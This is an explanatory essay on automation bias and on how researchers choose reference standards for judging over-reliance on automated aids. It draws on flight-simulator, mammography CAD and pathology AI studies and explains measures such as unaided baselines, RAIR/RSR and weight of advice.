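# Defining automation bias: reference standards for measuring over-reliance on automated systems

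## What automation bias means and why it needs a reference standard

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Researchers first studied it among airline pilots in the early 1990s and have since looked for it in medicine, law, the military and the everyday use of chatbots. An aid is any automated system that gives a person alerts, advice or answers, such as an alarm, an autopilot, a program that checks prescriptions or a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

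The hard part is deciding what counts as "too much". For example, a hospital doctor might use a prescribing program that suggests drugs and doses. The program suggests penicillin for a patient whose penicillin allergy is recorded two screens away. The doctor accepts the suggestion, and the patient has a reaction. Was the doctor biased, or only unlucky?

The outcome alone doesn't show whether the doctor relied too much on the program. Perhaps the program is right 999 times in 1,000, and a doctor who opened the allergy screen every time would see far fewer patients. Perhaps doctors who work without the program make the same mistake more often. Or perhaps this doctor has accepted every suggestion for a year, including several that a glance at the chart would have ruled out. Only the last case sounds like bias, because we compare this doctor's behaviour with what a more careful doctor would have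 done. A reference standard is whatever a researcher, lawmaker or investigator compares a person's behaviour with to decide whether that person relied on an aid too much, too little or appropriately.

### Omission, commission and complacency

Much of the later work starts from a 1996 definition by Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They defined automation bias as people's tendency to use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for actively seeking information and thinking it through. A cue is any alert, message or recommendation, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Designers usually intend an automated aid to be one of several sources of information, but a person who takes the shortcut stops consulting the others.

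In 1998, Mosier and other colleagues changed the wording to define automation bias as the errors that result from the shortcut. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) treat this version as the model of its kind in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. The change matters for measurement because a doctor who never opens the allergy screen has the tendency every day, but makes the errors only on days when the program is wrong.

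Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, defines two forms of these errors. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A pilot on autopilot makes an omission error if the altitude drifts slowly, the altimeter plainly disagrees with the flight plan, and the pilot does not correct the drift because no alert sounds. A commission error happens when people follow an aid's wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. The doctor who accepted the penicillin made a commission error.

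Skitka's definition of commission errors covers two different failings. A doctor might follow the program without looking at the chart, or might read the word "allergy" there and defer to the program anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. In their view, not looking resembles negligence, while deferring means giving the machine more authority than one's own assessment.

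Both forms require that contrary information was available. Without it, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction has made a mistake but shown no bias. Jovchevski and colleagues count information as available only if someone trained for the role could, with full effort, recognise that it contradicts the aid. A record in the system that takes too long to reach does not qualify, and they also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. This restriction is sensible, but it adds a further comparison because someone has to decide what workload is reasonable.

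Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should. Some researchers do not separate it from automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, treat the terms as interchangeable for simplicity. The problem is that a complacent person may go years without an error if the aid goes years without a fault, so counting errors will not identify them. Calling someone complacent is also a judgment, and the human-factors researcher Neville Moray objected to the word, arguing that nobody can apply it to an operator without first working out how often an ideal operator would check the system.

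### Misuse and disuse

People can also rely on an aid too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or under-use "disuse." Misuse can appear as poor monitoring or biased decisions, so it includes both complacency and automation bias. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

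False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It will sound about 11 times per 1,000 checks, and about 10 of those alarms will be false. An operator who stops responding could be under-using a device that never misses a fault, or reacting sensibly to one whose alarms are false ten times out of eleven. Which description is right depends on the harm from a missed fault and the burden of each response, and the operator's behaviour doesn't show either.

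### Reliance is not trust

Reliance differs from trust in that it is a behaviour rather than an attitude. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an aid will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In a sequence they borrow from social psychology, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the aid, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

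People also rely on aids they do not much trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not have much confidence in the reliability of risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They preferred to use the tools anyway because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions, so a questionnaire about trust would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this deference to institutional incentives and do not count it as automation bias.

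The reference standard for trust is the aid's true capabilities. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches those capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short. But calibrated trust does not guarantee the right behaviour in a given case. A doctor may correctly estimate the program's accuracy at 98% and still accept a suggestion that the open chart contradicts. For this reason, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as behaviour, and surveys of how much people trust an aid can at most help to explain it.

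### What makes an error a bias

Psychologists usually use "bias" to mean a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, rather than prejudice, its ordinary meaning. The philosopher Thomas Kelly put this definition into a general form in 2022. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) also describes a neutral sense, in which a bias is any assumption that steers a reasoner towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For instance, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which is usually right. A habit of believing automated systems could be a useful bias in this neutral sense. But people who warn of automation bias are criticising the habit, so they need a norm to judge it against.

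Bias also requires a pattern of error. Kelly imagines an incompetent referee who makes wrong calls at random, against both teams. This referee is bad at the job but not biased. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make a related point about a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their book *Noise* published on Maria Shriver's site. Biased shots land consistently to one side of the bull's-eye, while noisy shots scatter. An observer who sees only the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is invisible, can tell which team scatters its shots but not which team is closer to the centre. Similarly, without a reference standard, researchers can see how much people's reliance varies but not whether it is consistently too high or too low.

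A little arithmetic shows what a pattern adds. Write *r* = 1 when a person adopts the aid's answer in a given case and *r* = 0 when they reject it. Write *s* = 1 when the reference standard requires adopting the answer and *s* = 0 when it requires rejecting it. Over *n* cases the person's average deviation is

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ (*r* − *s*).

Suppose two doctors each initially disagree with 200 suggestions, 100 right and 100 wrong, and the reference standard is the correct answer. Doctor A accepts 30 of the wrong suggestions and rejects 10 of the right ones. Doctor B accepts 20 of the wrong ones and rejects 20 of the right ones. Both make 40 mistakes, but *d* = (30 − 10)/200 = +0.10 for Doctor A, a lean towards the program, and *d* = 0 for Doctor B. One wrong decision cannot establish automation bias, because a single wrongly accepted suggestion would look the same in either doctor's file. The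 psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that researchers often make the corresponding mistake on a larger scale by reading random error as systematic. He calls this tendency to find biases where there are none the "bias bias".

Even Doctor A's lean is a bias only relative to *s*. If wrongly rejecting a good suggestion does three times as much harm as wrongly accepting a bad one, a doctor who can't be certain which suggestions are good should lean towards accepting them.

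Kelly's account has critics, and two of their objections carry over to automation. A review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a referee who always confuses the same two fouls, for both teams alike. The errors are systematic, but the reviewer would call the referee incompetent, not biased. (Kelly's defence is that he is sharpening the concept of bias, which may mean departing from ordinary usage at the margins.) Similarly, a doctor who never learned which antibiotics are penicillins will repeatedly accept a program's bad suggestions, but would have prescribed the same drugs without it. To blame the error on reliance, a researcher has to know what would have happened without the aid.

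The reviewer also objects to Kelly's choice of norm. Kelly seems to count truth as a norm, so that people whom the evidence misleads depart from it. The reviewer replies that the norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, so people who once believed that the sun circles the earth were wrong but, given the evidence they had, not biased. Suppose the patient's allergy was not on any record and the program had an excellent history. The doctor who accepted the penicillin then went wrong by the standard of truth but not by the standard of evidence. A definition of automation bias seems to have to choose between these standards.

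### Over-reliance compared with what

Most definitions of automation bias describe it as over-reliance, which implies that there is a correct amount of reliance, but they do not specify that amount. Romeo and Conti define it as "the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it the tendency to "over-rely on an automated system". The European Union's AI Act also uses "over-relying" in its description of the term.

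Other definitions are more specific but still incomplete. Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as relying on LLMs beyond their capabilities. But capability is an average over many cases, and a person has to accept or reject one answer at a time. They also report that over-reliance is commonly defined as either adopting an output when it is wrong or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. The first part uses the correct answer as the standard, but the second doesn't specify what makes delegation undesirable. Romeo and Conti describe appropriate reliance as relying on automation when its information is accurate and not otherwise, but a person could do this every time only if they already knew the answers.

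Researchers have four standards that they can measure:

- Against unaided performance, people over-rely if the aid leads them into errors that comparable people doing the same task without it (the unaided baseline) would avoid.
- Against the correct answer, people over-rely when they accept advice that is wrong.
- Against the best amount of checking, people over-rely when they inspect the aid's work less often than its failure rate, the cost of a missed failure and their other duties call for.
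- Against rational choice, people over-rely when they follow the aid more than someone would who used all the available information correctly, and so fall short of the best expected score that such a person could attain (the rational benchmark).

The same conduct can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose doctors make 8 prescribing errors per 100 patients without the program and 3 with it, and all 3 come from accepting bad suggestions. The doctors do better overall with the program than without it, but measured against the correct answer, they accepted wrong advice 3 times per 100 patients. Whether they checked too little depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a wrong drug does. Whether they chose irrationally depends on whether anything in the charts could have distinguished the 3 bad suggestions from the good ones.

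Whichever standard a researcher picks, there is still the question of who sets the ground truth, meaning the answer that counts as correct when decisions are scored. A penicillin allergy is easy to confirm. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people now also ask LLMs about life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments, where over-reliance is harder to detect because there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

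The other question is whether the person or the design caused the deviation. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can promote both misuse and disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues list present-day counterparts: LLMs that cannot give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, interfaces that let users accept an answer without friction, and organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative. Someone chose to put the allergy record two screens away from the prescription. If it had been beside the drug's name, the same doctor with the same habits might have caught the error.

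## Comparing aided people with people working unaided

A researcher could test whether the prescribing program misled the doctor who accepted its suggestion of penicillin by giving the same patients to doctors who work without the program. If those doctors open the allergy record and choose another drug, the program caused the error. If they also prescribe penicillin, the case was hard or the doctors were careless, and the program contributed little to the error. On this view, automation bias is how much worse people do with an aid than without it.

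For any set of cases, let *e*ₐ be the error rate of people with the aid and *e*ᵤ the error rate of comparable people without it. The harm is

*h* = *e*ₐ − *e*ᵤ.

The best argument for this standard is that subtracting the unaided group's results from the aided group's removes the effects of whatever the two groups share, such as difficult cases, poor training or a cluttered screen. Comparing people's decisions with the correct answer doesn't remove these effects, because people get hard cases wrong with or without help.

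### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported what Aviation Today described as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main task, which took constant attention, was to use a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on the symbol for their own aircraft.

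Meanwhile the students watched a map and a set of gauges. When their aircraft passed a red or blue marker on the map, they had to press the matching button, as if radioing their position. When a gauge moved into its red zone, they had to press that gauge's button, and when three gauges did so together, a reset button. If a student didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge went back to normal and the student had missed the event. There were 100 such events across the eight flights.

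Half the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges and the map were always right, and told the aided group that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive at six others.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). Neither group received a prompt on these events and both had the same gauges, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the gap.

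The aided students watched their gauges less closely than people who had no aid. Excessive trust doesn't easily explain this, because the students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but Skitka records that they put the figure at about 81% on average. Aided students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility tended to make more errors.

The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The 65% figure is the more alarming number, but it isn't a comparison with unaided people, who have no directives to follow. The experimenters scored the aided students against the correct answer, which the gauges showed.

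### Airline pilots without a control group

Students who have just learned a task might lean on an aid more than professionals would. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment with airline pilots who were used to "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. On simulated flights, the pilots missed 55% of the automation failures that came without an alert.

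During the flight, the alerting system also displayed a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would help them confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, Aviation Today reports, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some also remembered seeing signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed, which Mosier and colleagues called "phantom memory". Asking people whether they checked may therefore be an unreliable way to measure checking.

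No pilots flew the same trips without the automation, so we can't determine from the 55% miss rate that Mosier and colleagues observed how much harm the automation did. The harm is 5 percentage points if unaided pilots would have missed 50% of the same problems, and 52 points if they would have missed 3%, as the unaided students did.

The engine shutdown is somewhat easier to interpret, since the pilots broke a rule they endorsed. But an old-fashioned fire bell might have had the same effect. Aviation Today mentions an experiment by other researchers in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The equipment seems to have made a large difference there, though some pilots shut the engine down without it.

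### Hard cases or a misleading aid

A control group is more necessary in medicine, because the cases an aid gets wrong are often the ones people also get wrong. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may show cancer, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, divided 60 cancers by how many unaided readers had missed them. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. So readers can be expected to have a high error rate on the cases where the software fails, even if they ignore it completely.

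Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) ran into this problem by accident in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. To study how readers behave when the CAD software misses a cancer, they assembled 60 cases, half of them cancers, on which it performed unusually badly. Of the 30 cancers, it had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers, using the software's output, recalled 52% of all the cancers and 21% of the unmarked ones.

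Taken alone, that could mean that the missing marks had misled the readers or that the cancers were nearly invisible. Alberdi and colleagues had not planned an unaided group, but they then recruited 19 other readers, who saw the same mammograms without the software's output. These readers recalled 46% of the unmarked cancers.

Both explanations were partly right. Readers missed 79% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. If the two groups were comparable, about two thirds of the misses with the software would have happened anyway, and the aid caused the rest, a difference of 25 percentage points. Six senior readers later re-examined the 30 cancers, knowing where each one was. From their answers, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on film. Excluding those six, readers still missed more of the unmarked cancers with the software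 (67%) than without it (46%).

It is less certain whether the groups were comparable. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to them at random because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. Each group had seven radiographers, but the aided group also had 12 radiologists and one breast clinician, while the unaided group had six radiologists and six breast clinicians. The unaided readers recalled 14% of healthy patients, compared with 10% for the aided readers, so they may have found more cancers partly because they were more willing to recall patients in general.

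One way to allow for this is Youden's index, the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy patients recalled. It is 0 for a reader who can't tell the two apart and 1 for a perfect reader. From the averages above, the index is 0.52 − 0.10 = 0.42 for the aided group and 0.68 − 0.14 = 0.54 for the unaided group. So the unaided readers were better at telling cancers from healthy cases, not just more willing to recall patients. But this might be because they were more skilled readers, rather than because they worked without the aid.

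A control group also can't correct for something that affects only the aided people. All 20 aided readers had taken part in an earlier trial, where the software missed about three in ten cancers. In the new set it missed two in three, and Alberdi and colleagues deliberately did not warn them. Readers who had learned that an unmarked mammogram was usually normal were relying on experience that no longer applied. The 25-point difference may well overstate what happens in a clinic, where it would be unusual for the software to get worse so suddenly.

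Another mammography study, reported by Patient Care Online, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Radiologists identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it. Among all cancers that appeared within a year, though, the figures were nearly the same, at 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it.

### Which cases to count

The harm *h* depends heavily on which cases are counted. When the aid is silent or wrong, its influence will mostly push people towards the error, although an obviously wrong suggestion might occasionally prompt someone to look again. A researcher who counts only these cases is therefore almost certain to find harm from any aid that people pay attention to, even an excellent one.

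The flight-simulator experiment, for example, can support opposite conclusions about whether the aid helped. In the abstract of their 1999 paper, Skitka and colleagues write that participants without the aid "out-performed" those with it. But they also report totals for all 100 events, and on those the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for the unaided students.

The published averages are enough to work out where the difference came from:

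| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | −3.93 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other unaided figures from the total. It provides the missing baseline for commission errors, since it shows that unaided students made almost no mistakes at the moments when the aid gave wrong directives. The aid therefore seems to have caused the 65% error rate.

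The table also suggests that 3% is not a good estimate of how often unaided people make mistakes in general. Unaided students missed only 3% of the six silent events but failed to respond correctly to 18% of the 88 ordinary ones. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since any button press counted as noticing a silent event but only the right button counted on an ordinary one. The comparison of 41% with 3% is still fair because the same lenient rule applied to both groups.

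Whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Let *p* be the share of cases on which it fails, *G* the average gain in accuracy on each case where it works, and *L* the average loss on each case where it fails. The net effect per case is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which is zero when *p* = *G*/(*G* + *L*). In the simulator, *G* was 11.18/88, or about 0.13, and *L* was (2.26 + 3.93)/12, or about 0.52. The break-even failure rate is therefore about 20%. The aid failed on 12% of events, so it came out ahead. This assumes that students would have behaved the same way with a worse aid, which is doubtful, because people who see more failures would probably rely on it less.

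Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each, most with ice building up on the wing or tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display of where the ice was, and nine had a display that recommended what to do. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than the unaided group when the information was accurate, and worse when it was not.

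*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the same experiment and adds stall rates. The experimenters randomly assigned pilots to groups, which makes this comparison cleaner than the mammography one. Unaided pilots stalled 30% of the time. Aided pilots stalled 18% of the time with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

The break-even failure rate here is 12/(12 + 59), or about 17%, and the information was wrong 30% of the time. If it was also wrong on 30% of the approaches for which the experimenters counted stalls, the aided pilots' overall stall rate was about 39%, which is higher than the rate without an aid. These figures are rough because each group had only nine pilots. But in both experiments, a failure of the aid worsened performance four to five times as much as a success improved it, so an aid that is right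 80% of the time may be of no use.

Counting all cases gives every event equal weight, though a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are very different harms. An average effect of zero may also hide large effects in opposite directions.

For example, in the trial that the aided mammogram readers had earlier taken part in, 50 readers each examined 180 mammograms with and without CAD, and there was no significant difference on average. When Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed the data, they found that the 44 less discriminating readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with CAD, or roughly 32 more in almost 2,000 readings. The six most discriminating readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the difficult cancers with CAD, or roughly 13 fewer in about 90 readings. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes the design problem as balancing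 gains for certain patients against damage to others.

The re-analysis was exploratory, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results. The six readers with the best unaided scores will also include some who were lucky, and lucky readers tend to do worse the next time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because a reader's overall ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught. With only 50 readers and a p-value of 0.08, however, the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence.

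Whether to count only the aid's failures or all the cases depends on the purpose. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the total over all its patients, weighted by the harm of each kind of error. A researcher testing whether the software causes particular errors has to compare aided people with a control group on the aid's failures. Neither number is enough to tell whether people relied on the aid too much. The aided students got five more events in 100 right than the unaided students, but they also got six wrong that they would have got right by following their gauges.

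### Who belongs in the control group

The comparison assumes that the aided and unaided groups are alike in several ways, including workload. In the simulator, both groups had the same joystick task, performed it about equally well, and rated the experiment as equally difficult, so the comparison was a clean test of the aid. In real workplaces, though, managers often install an aid so that people can do more. Suppose doctors see 20 patients a day without the prescribing program and 30 with it, and they make more errors with it. The program may be misleading them, or they may be tired. A researcher can study automation bias by holding the number of patients constant. Letting the number rise is also useful, because it shows how errors change when the hospital adopts the program, but it mixes the program's effect with that of the extra work.

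Skill is easier to equalise if the same people work in both conditions, as in the 50-reader trial. The organisers randomised the order of the conditions and left at least a week between them so that readers would be less likely to remember the images. When Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's two decisions on the same case, the decisions differed in about 28% of comparisons. Some of those differences must reflect the ordinary inconsistency of experts, who often change their minds about borderline images. Having the readers judge some cases twice without the software would help separate this inconsistency from the software's effect.

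Without the aid, more than one person may do the task. In breast screening, two readers may examine each mammogram, and the trial's organisers wanted to know whether a less qualified reader with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. Software that slightly improves one reader's performance could still help less than a second reader would.

However, adding a second person does not necessarily give a better baseline. In another experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the aid. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did reduce commission errors, from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

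The most awkward problem is that relying on automation can worsen the unaided performance used as the baseline. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes research indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need to adapt to unexpected situations. If so, a control group of pilots who normally fly with automation will do worse than pilots who never had it, and the comparison will make automation look more helpful than it is.

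For example, suppose a hospital introduces a prescribing program. Doctors using it miss 40% of its bad suggestions, while doctors working without it make the same mistakes in 5% of those cases, so the measured harm is 35 percentage points. Ten years later, doctors using the program still miss 40%, but they have forgotten how to prescribe without it and make the same mistakes 30% of the time when it is switched off. The measured harm has fallen to 10 points, so by this standard automation bias has shrunk by more than two thirds, even though patients are no safer and doctors depend on the program more than before.

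A researcher could keep using the original 5%, but the drugs and the patients will have changed since it was measured. Or the hospital could have some doctors regularly prescribe without the program to stay in practice, as some pilots do by flying with the automation off. That would preserve a baseline, but it would expose some patients to any extra errors unaided doctors make.

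## Counting how often people accept wrong advice

Many researchers measure reliance against the correct answer because, unlike doctors' unaided performance, it doesn't change as doctors lose practice. For example, penicillin remains the wrong drug for a patient who is allergic to it. By this standard, accepting a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

Studies of AI advice use this standard more than any other. It is simple and needs no control group. It classifies each case, so a hospital can find the suggestions that misled its doctors. The hospital can also find doctors who reject good advice, whom it would miss if it investigated only the errors that the program caused.

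### An answer before the advice and another after it

A final answer alone doesn't show whether the doctor followed the program or would have prescribed penicillin anyway. To find out without a control group, researchers borrowed a design from studies of human advice. In this design, which Ibrahim and colleagues call the judge-advisor framework, the person gives an answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

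Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design to define four outcomes:

- Correct AI reliance: the first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person switches.
- Under-reliance: the first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person doesn't switch.
- Correct self-reliance: the first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person doesn't switch.
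- Over-reliance: the first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person switches.

They summarise these outcomes in two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = (cases of correct AI reliance) / (cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right)

RSR = (cases of correct self-reliance) / (cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong).

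For example, suppose a doctor judges whether a drug is safe for each of 100 patients, before and after seeing a program's verdict. The doctor's first judgment matches the program's for 70 patients. Of the other 30, the program is right in 20 cases and the doctor in 10. The doctor switches to the program's answer in 12 of the 20 cases, so RAIR is 12/20 = 0.60. The doctor also switches in 4 of the 10 cases and keeps the right answer in the other 6, so RSR is 6/10 = 0.60. The reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the doctor adopts the program's answer, is 16/30, or 53%.

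Neither ratio uses the 70 agreements. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the program or on their own judgment. If the doctor abandons an answer that the program has just confirmed, it's hard to say they relied on either.

The two ratios should be read together. A doctor who always follows the program has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a doctor who always ignores it has the reverse. A doctor who switches at random in 60% of disagreements would average an RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.40. The ratios add up to 1 in all three cases because none of these doctors distinguishes right advice from wrong. RAIR + RSR − 1 therefore measures how well someone makes that distinction. This is Youden's index, which was applied earlier to mammograms. The doctor in the example scores 0.20.

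In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. The system was 86% accurate in general, but the experimenters chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. When the advice came without explanations, participants had an RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. This RSR means that they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They were mostly reluctant to switch, though Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

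A second group also saw which words in the review had influenced the AI. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, while their RSR was about the same, at 69.5%. The explanations seem to have helped people distinguish good advice from bad, but only a little, and the difference in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

Other explanations have mixed effects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that highlighted features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Publishing only one of the ratios could make the examples look like a clear success or a clear failure.

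### Radiologists with falsified suggestions

Accuracy can drop greatly when advice is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each mammogram, but the experimenters had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

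These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, without an unaided baseline. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists therefore includes any help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. For example, if they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and the right ones raised it by about 20.

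The experiment avoids one problem with the mammography software, which tended to fail on the hardest cancers. The experimenters chose which suggestions to falsify, so the wrong ones didn't have to fall on difficult cases. That makes it more likely that the suggestions themselves caused much of the drop.

The two groups of radiologists were less than 3 points apart when the suggestions were right and almost 26 points apart when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only while the system was working well would hardly notice the difference between more and less experienced readers. The experienced radiologists may have been more willing to overrule the system, or they may have known the correct rating more often. The radiologists did not commit to a rating before seeing the suggestion, so the results don't show whether those who accepted a wrong one had given up a correct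 rating or never had one.

The figures also show some under-reliance. When the suggestion was right, about one in five of the inexperienced radiologists' ratings was incorrect, which means they had rejected correct advice.

### Correct answers that advice overturned

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, isolated the cases where people gave up a correct answer. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the estimates with an AI system's predictions. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the level required for a type of DNA sequencing.

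In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, participants switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found across medical specialties.

That rate seems low partly because the denominator is all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant's first estimate was already wrong. Bad advice could not have overturned a correct answer in those cases, so RSR would leave them out. If the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong in 150 cases, for instance, participants would have given up their correct answer in about 25% of them.

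The count can also miss improvements in accuracy, because an estimate can get much closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line. Participants' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. Yet the count makes the AI look slightly harmful, with 38 answers changed from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

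For numerical estimates like these, researchers often use the weight of advice instead of counting switches. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 1 means adopting it completely, and a negative weight means moving away from it. The formula divides by zero when the initial estimate equals the advice, so initial agreement is uninformative here too.

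The weight of advice measures how much the advice changed an estimate, but not whether the change made it more accurate. The pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% has a weight of 0.5 whatever the true percentage is. If it is 38%, the move reduced a large error, but if it is 22%, the move made a nearly correct estimate worse.

A weight can be judged too high only against a benchmark. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. A clearly better adviser would deserve more than 0.5. On a variant of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1, their participants averaged 0.51. They describe this as a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that participants moved their estimates towards the AI's number, and they treat anchoring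 as a form of automation bias. The average is high compared with the weight people usually give advice, but it almost exactly matches the rational benchmark they cite.

### What a first answer changes

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 asked people for an answer before showing them the advice. The main objection to this design is that asking first changes the behaviour researchers want to measure. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may anchor on their own first answer. They also point out that many real decisions have no stage at which a person decides alone.

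I think anchoring is only part of the problem, because a doctor who has to prescribe before seeing the suggestion has to look at the chart first.

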